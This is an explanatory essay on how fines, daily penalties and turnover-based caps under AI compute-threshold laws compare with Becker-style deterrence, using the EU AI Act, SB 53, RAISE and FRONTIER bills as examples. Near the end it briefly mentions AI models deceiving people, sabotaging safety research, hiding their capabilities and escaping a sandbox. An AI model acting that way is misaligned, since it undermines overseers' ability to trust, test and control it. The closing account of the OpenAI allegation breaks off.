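# Graduated Penalties and Averaging Periods for AI Compute and Reporting Thresholds

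## What compute caps and reporting thresholds require

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all contain requirements that apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a set amount altogether. A *graduated penalty* for breaking such rules rises with the size, duration or repetition of the breach. An *averaging period* is the span of time over which a regulator averages a quantity before comparing it with the limit, so that a low year can offset a high one. The practical question is whether a given design deters breaches or lets a rich developer pay to exceed the limit. AI penalties have hardly any track record, so much of the evidence comes from car emissions, pollution, banking, merger control and student lending.

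### Counting compute

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. (FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.) The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

A language model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for large models that use all their parameters on every token: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number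 of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission puts the peak of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days. The same cluster would take nearly eight months to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American laws.

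Regulators chose training compute mainly because they can get the figure early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, lists four advantages: compute tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost, which limits the rules to the best-funded companies. The study also acknowledges that the link to capability has weakened. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation, and newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation during use, which a training total leaves out.

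The AI Act refers to the *cumulative* amount of computation, which the European Commission reads as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The total covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.

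The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A very capable model can therefore have a low official total. Definitions also differ between jurisdictions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It has no list of exclusions like the Commission's.

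### When exceeding the number is a breach

A *cap* is a number above which the activity is forbidden. A *reporting threshold* is a number above which the activity remains lawful but the developer must report it and often meet further duties. The three enacted laws in the table and the American bill all use reporting thresholds, while the caps have only been proposed.

| Rule | Training compute | What follows above the number | Status in early December 2026 |
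|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety and transparency disclosures | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | File disclosures, publish risk documents, report incidents | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
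| US FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish reports and report incidents; larger developers also register and undergo audits | Bill, pending in committee |
| Proposed international agreements | Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP | Training prohibited | Proposals only |

California's SB 53 was the first US state law of its kind, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow it closely, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original RAISE Act had also required that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million. The final version dropped that test and copied California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its heaviest duties fall on a second tier of "large frontier developers",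 according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

The FRONTIER Act has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own frontier-safety duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and RAISE as targets. That may change, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws.

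*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals, four of which set numerical caps on training compute. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25. The other two proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti and colleagues, set the cap at 10^27. Three of the four add a lower tier where training is allowed under supervision. Scher and colleagues would monitor training from 10^22, while the two proposals with the highest caps would require a licence from 10^25.

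The same training run can therefore be a crime under one set of rules, require a filing under another and not be covered by a third. For example, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission in the EU, but the model is below the compute thresholds in California and New York. The Miotti and Aguirre proposals would require a licence for it. It would be at twice the cap in Al Ramiah's proposal and twenty times the cap in Scher's.

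The developer breaks the rule by going over the number only in the last two cases. Under a reporting threshold, the breach is failing to report or failing to carry out the duties that apply above the threshold. In the EU, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing *systemic risk*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that places the model on the European market) must then test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. The duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition,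 so the provider cannot delay them by failing to notify. It will probably also be in breach for not carrying out the evaluations and safeguards it owed in the meantime.

A provider may also contest the classification by arguing, along with its notification, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold when it judges these arguments. The size of the excess does not otherwise change the basic duties, which are the same at 1.1 × 10^25 as at 10^27.

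One provision of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to a cap. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, so failing to file would make the activity itself unlawful. Whether a company is a large frontier developer depends on its compute and on its revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. The provision is still a reporting rule, because the developer can fix the violation by completing a form and paying a fee, whereas no form would fix a breach of a 10^24 cap.

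### Whether the EU number has changed

The EU threshold still appears to be 10^25, after more than a year of pressure to change it. The Commission can revise the number on its own through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, though tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the AI Act that took effect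 on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the law but left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Enforcement of those duties began on schedule in August, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

Proposals differ on whether compute thresholds and caps should rise or fall over time. Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which has to rise as everyone trains with more compute. The FRONTIER Act reflects the same assumption, since its regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cap meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall over time, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute that capability requires. Both arguments seem right for their own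 purpose, so a developer planning several years ahead should expect reporting thresholds to loosen and any cap to tighten.

### Two weeks' notice and a 30% margin

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Providers usually know before the model meets the threshold, because large training runs need a compute budget in advance. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the main run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification includes the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to produce it.

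A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the model's compute, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release. Suppose a company releases a model at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and later plans another 1.0 × 10^24 of training by reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The two-week notification period starts when the company can foresee this, which may be well before the extra training begins.

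Under the guidelines, a provider may use any method to estimate these figures, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

If a developer estimates that its model used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate counts as accurate as long as the true amount is within 30% of it, between 0.63 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^25. At the top of that range, the model is 17% over the threshold, but the developer has sent no notification because its estimate was under the threshold. (The Commission could still find the figure in the technical documentation, which it can request.) The true amount could also be over the threshold for any other estimate above about 0.77 × 10^25, which is the threshold divided by 1.3. Conversely, a developer that notifies at an estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 0.98 × 10^25.

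It is harder to say whether the first developer has broken the law. The Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used to train a model, while under the guidelines providers are to act on their estimates, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. An honest, documented estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 would probably be a good defence against a fine. If the developer chose that figure because it was the lowest it could defend, the figure is not its best judgement, but proving that would take evidence about the chips and how long they ran.

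Under a reporting threshold, an error of this size delays notification and leaves a period without the extra safeguards. The consequences would be more serious under a cap, because a developer could plan for an estimate exactly at the limit and run 30% over it without misreporting anything. A 10^25 cap with the EU's margin would in effect permit 1.3 × 10^25. A treaty could close the gap by counting the top of the error range instead of the middle, but this would stop some developers who were actually below the cap.

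Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation. To deter one, a fine has to outweigh the gain from the breach, even after allowing for the chance that nobody imposes it. A fine for breaking a cap can rise with the excess, while a fine for failing to report more naturally rises with the days of delay and the number of repeat offences. Averaging over several years suits limits on a yearly quantity better than limits on a single model. Under reporting rules, the regulator learns most of what it knows from the developer, so a heavy fine for late disclosure may persuade a developer to disclose nothing. For a company that can absorb any fine, the remaining tools are suspension (a temporary order to stop) and revocation (the withdrawal of a licence or of access to the market).

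## When a fine outweighs the gain from a breach

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. People break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by putting the same time and money to another use. Suppose a breach brings a gain of Y, and the authorities detect it and impose a fine of f with probability p. The offender ends up with Y − f after paying the fine and with Y otherwise. Becker wrote the value of this gamble as

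EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. An offender who cares only about the average result values the gamble at Y − pf. The breach pays if that figure is above zero, so the fine deters it when

p × f ≥ Y

The *expected penalty* is p × f, the probability of having to pay the fine multiplied by its size. The smallest fine that deters is the gain from the breach divided by that probability. For a breach that gains $10 million, this is $20 million if the regulator catches half of such breaches and $100 million if it catches one in ten. A fine equal to the gain is too small unless detection is certain, because an offender who is fined half the time still keeps half the profit on average.

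Attitudes to risk complicate this a little. A 10% larger fine deters an offender who dislikes risk more than a 10% higher chance of conviction does, and the reverse is true for an offender who enjoys risk. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more, and inferred that the criminals liked risk. A large company facing a fine it can easily afford is probably close to risk-neutral, so the simple condition should work for a frontier developer.

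### A flat fine and a large excess

A hypothetical developer is under a cap of 100 units of compute a year. It has enough chips to use 300, and each unit above the cap is worth $10 million to it. The regulator detects a breach of any size with probability 0.5 and then imposes a flat fine of $500 million, so the expected penalty for a breach is $250 million.

| Units above the cap | Gain ($M) | Expected fine ($M) | Net result ($M) |
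|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 250 | −150 |
| 25 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 50 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 |

Any excess over 25 units is profitable, and the full excess is the most profitable. The fine therefore deters only small breaches, although the regulator presumably wanted to deter large ones more.

The $1,750 million is the average of the $2,000 million an undetected developer keeps and the $1,500 million a detected one keeps after the fine. More inspectors would not solve the problem, because the developer profits from the full excess even when it is caught. Certain detection would only raise the break-even point from 25 units to 50. At the original odds of detection, a flat fine would have to reach $4,000 million, eight times its present size, to remove the profit from the full excess.

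The constant $10 million per unit is a simplification. Becker expected the gain from each further offence to shrink, and the gain from extra compute may shrink too. But the last units could be worth more than all the others if they let a developer release a model before its rivals.

### Why the fine cannot simply be larger

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected fine, which is the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. Detection costs money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and give them ruinous fines. Becker saw one practical obstacle, which is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the fine is that large.

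The offender's assets also limit the fine. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) points out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so someone with too few assets will commit harmful acts that a larger fine would have prevented. If the developer in the example had only $1,000 million in assets, the expected penalty could never exceed $500 million, and any excess over 50 units would be profitable even under a statute that allowed a $4,000 million fine. (This assumes that the regulator cannot also seize the proceeds of the breach.) A statutory maximum has the same effect on a company that could afford to pay more.

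A very large flat fine also fails to discourage offenders from making an offence worse. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called this extra discouragement *marginal deterrence* and used a thief to show what happens without it. If the penalty for taking $5 is the loss of a hand, the thief may as well take $5,000.

Suppose the regulator estimates that a unit is worth $10 million and imposes the $4,000 million fine. If the estimate is correct, the developer stays at the cap. If a unit is actually worth $11 million, 10% more than estimated, the full excess brings in $2,200 million against an expected penalty of $2,000 million, so the developer breaks the cap. It goes straight to 300 units, the most it can manage, because the fine doesn't increase after the first unit over the cap.

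An accidental breach has a similar result. A developer that finds in October that it has miscounted and is already five units over has incurred the whole expected penalty. Each further unit is worth $10 million, so it has no financial reason to stop.

Stigler proposed that expected penalties should rise with the gain at every size of offence, so that a larger breach is never more profitable than a smaller one. The fine can rise with the excess. The probability of detection can too, because the authorities pursue serious offenders more tenaciously and 200 extra units are probably harder to hide than ten. In the example, though, the increase in detection alone would achieve little. Even with a 0.9 probability of detection for the full excess, the $500 million fine has an expected cost of $450 million, against a gain of $2,000 million.

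Stigler also observed that punishing innocent people encourages offences, because obeying the rule then offers less protection. Compute estimates are uncertain enough for this to matter. If a compliant developer has a 10% chance of a wrongful $500 million fine, a breach raises its chance of being fined only from 10% to 50%. The breach therefore adds $200 million to its expected costs instead of $250 million, which makes any excess of more than 20 units profitable.

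### A price or a sanction

Unlike the discussion so far, Becker did not assume that every breach should be stopped. In his model, when catching offenders costs nothing, the best fine equals the harm that the offence does to others. Offenders then go ahead and pay the fine only if their gain is larger than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or truck it to a disposal site. If the fine equals the harm, the firm pollutes only when trucking would cost more than the damage, which is the ideal outcome in their model.

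With imperfect detection, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the probability of paying it. If the full excess in the running example does $800 million of harm and the developer has a 50% chance of paying, the fine should be $1,600 million. A developer that exceeds the cap then expects to pay $800 million and comes out $1,200 million ahead on average. On this view nothing has gone wrong, because the developer has covered the harm on average and society has gained from the extra compute.

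Becker acknowledged the objection that fines let people buy offences as they buy bread. He retold a newspaper cartoon in which a sign on a police car lists a speed limit of 30 miles an hour and a $5 fine for every mile above it, and invites drivers to pick a speed they can afford. He replied that every punishment is a price in some unit, such as six months in jail for stealing a car.

The law professor Robert Cooter disagreed in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* summarises. Cooter defined a price as money that people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. With a price, the cost rises gradually as someone does more of the activity, whereas with a sanction it jumps at the limit, typically by more than enough to deter most people. Few people are then close to indifferent about complying,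 so moderate changes in the sanction have little effect on their behaviour, but moving the limit does change it. For a penalty to work as a sanction in this sense, its expected cost must exceed any gain the offender could make.

The flat $500 million fine makes the expected cost jump at the threshold, but it is too small to be a sanction for this developer and works more like a one-time fee for crossing. Spread over the full excess, the expected cost is $1.25 million per unit, while each unit is worth $10 million.

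Cooter's test for choosing between a price and a sanction depends on what officials can find out. If they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is best overall, they should set a price and let people decide. This suits a pollutant that does roughly the same damage per tonne wherever it comes from. If officials know what correct conduct looks like but cannot measure the harm, they should set a standard and impose a sanction for violating it.

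A compute cap fits the other case, though imperfectly. Its supporters fear that a training run could produce a dangerous capability, and nobody can reliably put a dollar figure on the risk added by each extra unit of compute. But officials don't know the correct limit very well either, since proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under Cooter's test, the choice depends on which information is easier to obtain, and a defensible limit still seems easier to find than a defensible price for the risk. If so, once the penalty is large enough, the level of the cap deserves more debate than the exact size of the fine.

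Irreversible harm weakens the case for treating a fine as a price, even on Becker's own terms. Becker favoured fines partly because they compensate victims and leave them no worse off than before. Money cannot do that when the harm is irreversible, and in a large enough disaster the damages would far exceed the developer's assets. For offences that always do more harm than good, the best fine in Becker's model is one high enough to end them altogether. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that "fine equals damage" and "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a single rule, which weighs the full cost of allowing one more offence, including the cost of preventing it.

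The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether some breaches would do more good than harm, and who should decide. Someone who favours a price can argue that a sanction would block training above the cap even for a model that would speed up medical research. Defenders of the cap can reply that a developer should apply for an exemption beforehand, instead of judging its own case and paying afterwards. Stigler would also question whether an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society at all. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving out such gains would justify stronger, possibly complete, deterrence.

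A sanction suits a duty to report because the harm from a late notification is hard to measure, while the legal deadline makes it clear what correct conduct is.

### What fines have done in practice

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child for coming ten or more minutes late. This was about $2.70 at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres were the control group. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

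Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. The average was about 16 while the fine was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the control group, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. One is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy. That would also explain why lateness stayed high after the centre removed the fine. The other is that parents took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse was coming. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and before the fine some may have feared that the centre would expel their child.

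The second explanation applies more easily to companies. A developer that is unsure how a government would react to a breach may fear losing its licence or market access. If the law then sets a fixed, affordable fine as the only penalty, the developer has less to fear. The Haifa study does not show that fines in general backfire. Its fine was tiny and late parents were certain to incur it, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

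Larger penalties on businesses have reduced violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills were spread across 23 regulatory jurisdictions, most of them states, and had to report their discharges every month. Just under half exceeded their limits at least once, and regulators penalised few of the violations they knew about. An additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined, which responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine.

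The mills reported their own pollution, so some of the improvement could have come from managers who falsified figures because they feared a fine. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported compliance after a fine differed when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. This check would not detect a mill that cut its pollution only during inspections.

In terms of Becker's condition, the mills seem to have raised their estimate of p after seeing a neighbour pay. The Haifa parents may have learned from their fine that f was small. Both lessons could apply to AI, where there are few frontier developers and all of them would study the first penalty closely. It would show that the regulator is willing to act, and its size would show how much a breach costs. If other developers in the running example raised their estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.9 after seeing a rival pay $500 million,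 they would still expect to net $1,550 million from the full excess.

The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average mileage for a carmaker's fleet. Regulators charged a penalty for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a fleet fell short (Harvard EELP, *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties*, 2025). Shepardson (2025), in *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties for last three*, reported that Chrysler's parent company, Stellantis, paid nearly $400 million for 2016 through 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020. General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. A company that pays for five years in a row has probably concluded that paying costs less than complying. Still, Stellantis might have fallen further short without the penalties.

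The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, then cut the maximum penalty to $0.00 but left the standards in place, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) describes the change as protecting the American car industry from significant fines. Schwab's *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025) reports that the regulator also applied it to model years back to 2022. Carmakers that had missed the standard in those years therefore kept whatever they had saved, while those that had spent money to meet it would not have been fined for missing it.

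A company deciding whether to break a rule therefore also has to estimate the chance that the fine will be cancelled before it falls due. Stellantis did not pay its fines for 2019 and 2020 until 2024, and a delay that long leaves time for lobbying and a change of government. If the developer in the running example sees a 40% chance that the legislature will cancel the fine first, its probability of paying drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected penalty falls to $150 million, and any excess of more than 15 units is profitable. A regulator could shorten the delay by requiring the developer to deposit the money while it appeals.

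## How AI laws set the size of the fine

Becker's condition compares the expected penalty with the gain from the breach, but none of the main AI laws and bills ties its fine to that gain. Legislators have instead used a fixed sum per violation, a daily sum, a share of the company's turnover, or a share of the model's training cost. Most of these figures are maximums, and a court or regulator can impose much less.

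### A fixed sum for each violation

California's SB 53 penalizes *large frontier developers*, which are companies above the law's compute threshold that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document, make a materially false statement about their compliance or fail to report a safety incident, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, but safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can bring their own cases.

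Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a report on each frontier model and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue grows.

The legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in 2025 as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

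New York also lowered the fines in its RAISE Act. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act allows $1 million and $3 million, and the state attorney general must sue to collect. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315, which also allows up to $3 million for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

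The fine for a long breach under these laws depends on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose a developer leaves a required document unpublished for 30 days. In California, the maximum fine is $1 million if the whole failure is one violation and $30 million if each day is a new one. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so they could be harsher than a federal rule that does. That would require a court to split one failure into many violations. Treating one missing document as one violation seems at least as natural, and a developer's lawyers would argue for it.

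South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has by far the smallest maximum fine. The science ministry can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaches such as ignoring a corrective order. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

### A sum for each day

The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting section, and each day that a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A developer that publishes a report 30 days late could therefore be fined up to $30 million, or $60 million for two such reports. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the same maximum applies to a second section, which requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors.

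The U.S. Attorney General could sue for the penalty and for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. Any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports could do the same. If federal and state officials sue over the same violations, the state case has to wait for the federal one.

The same bill sets a much lower penalty for a large developer that fails to register, although the registration rule comes closest to a cap. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets this penalty at $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for a late report. The registration clause is in the reporting section, so a prosecutor might argue that the $1 million maximum also applies, but courts usually apply the more specific clause, which here is the $10,000 one. An unregistered developer would probably worry more about an injunction than about the fine.

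Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would set a minimum fine instead of a maximum. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. A developer that did not would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The bill defines the models it covers by what they can do and has no compute threshold.

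The Attorney General would have to give a developer notice and seven days to comply before fining it. A developer could therefore release a model early, wait for the notice, withdraw the model within the week, and keep whatever it had earned without paying a fine. The bill has no cosponsors, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, and King & Spalding thinks it is unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

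A companion bill from Warner grades the daily fine by fault. It would require data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use. A negligent failure to report would cost up to $50,000 a day, and a knowing failure or a materially misleading report up to $100,000 a day. The draft names no federal regulator to collect the fines, so it is unclear who would enforce the bill in states that chose not to.

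### A share of turnover

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, including a developer that has raised billions from investors but hasn't started selling anything.

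The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model it wants to evaluate. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which gives some protection to a developer whose honest compute estimate is slightly too low.

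Under Article 101, the Commission sets the fine by weighing the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, rather than by counting violations or days. It also considers any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Before deciding, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The provider can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

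A maximum fine set as a share of turnover keeps pace with a company's growth better than a fixed sum does, but it poorly reflects what the company gains from a particular breach. If a search company and a specialist AI laboratory commit the same breach with the same model, the search company faces a larger maximum fine because its turnover includes advertising revenue.

### A share of training cost

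California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, would have based the maximum penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

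Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This objection to choosing models by size and cost would apply whatever the fine was.

Training cost is the closest of the four bases to compute, because a larger run costs more and so carries a larger maximum fine. It also allows a fine on a developer with no revenue. But the percentages were low. If a developer has a 50% chance of paying, a 10% penalty adds an expected 5% to its compute bill, and a 30% penalty adds 15%. A developer that expects a model to earn several times its training cost would barely notice the 5%. Training cost also falls as chips and algorithms improve, so the same capability would carry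 a smaller fine each year.

### The penalties on one scale

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, in its securities filing of 2 November 2026. The table shows how long the company would take to bring in revenue equal to each penalty. The last column shows how far the hypothetical developer from the running example must exceed its cap before a breach becomes profitable. That developer gains $10 million from each unit above the cap and has a 50% chance of paying the penalty.

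| Penalty | Amount ($M) | Time for Anthropic to take in this much | Excess above which the breach pays (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, maximum | 0.02 | 9 seconds | 0.001 |
| SB 53, one violation | 1 | 8 minutes | 0.05 |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | 3 | 23 minutes | 0.15 |
| FRONTIER Act, a year without registration | 3.65 | 28 minutes | 0.2 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, minimum for a year | 36.5 | 5 hours | 2 |
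| SB 1047, first violation on a $1 billion run | 100 | 13 hours | 5 |
| FRONTIER Act, one late report for a year | 365 | 2 days | 18 |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $68 billion | 2,040 | 11 days | 102 |

The last row assumes a full year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Even then, the developer would profit from the full excess of 200 units, which is worth $2 billion against an expected fine of $1.02 billion. Removing that profit would take a fine of $4 billion, which is 3% of a turnover of about $133 billion.

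The EU figure also overstates the fine for a company growing this fast, because the Commission has to use the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million, less than one day's revenue at the 2026 rate. In the running example, a fine of that size makes any excess over about 8 units profitable, rather than any excess over 102.

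If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a decision in early 2027 would use turnover from 2026. A slow investigation would therefore raise the maximum fine for a developer whose sales are growing and lower it for one whose sales are shrinking.

These penalties are all for failing to report, publish or take precautions, not for exceeding a compute cap. A developer usually gains less from such failures than from 200 extra units of compute. A fine of $1 million is probably enough to make a company file a form that costs a few thousand dollars to prepare.

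The fine may be too small to deter a violation when compliance would delay a release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Suppose the report is not ready and the new model would add 1% to Anthropic's revenue. Each day of delay would cost the company $1.85 million, more than the maximum fine for one violation. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, releasing on time without the report would cost at most $1 million a day, so the developer would still lose less money by releasing than by waiting, even if it was certain to be fined.

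### The first allegation under SB 53

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so releasing the model without these safeguards would violate the law, as Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

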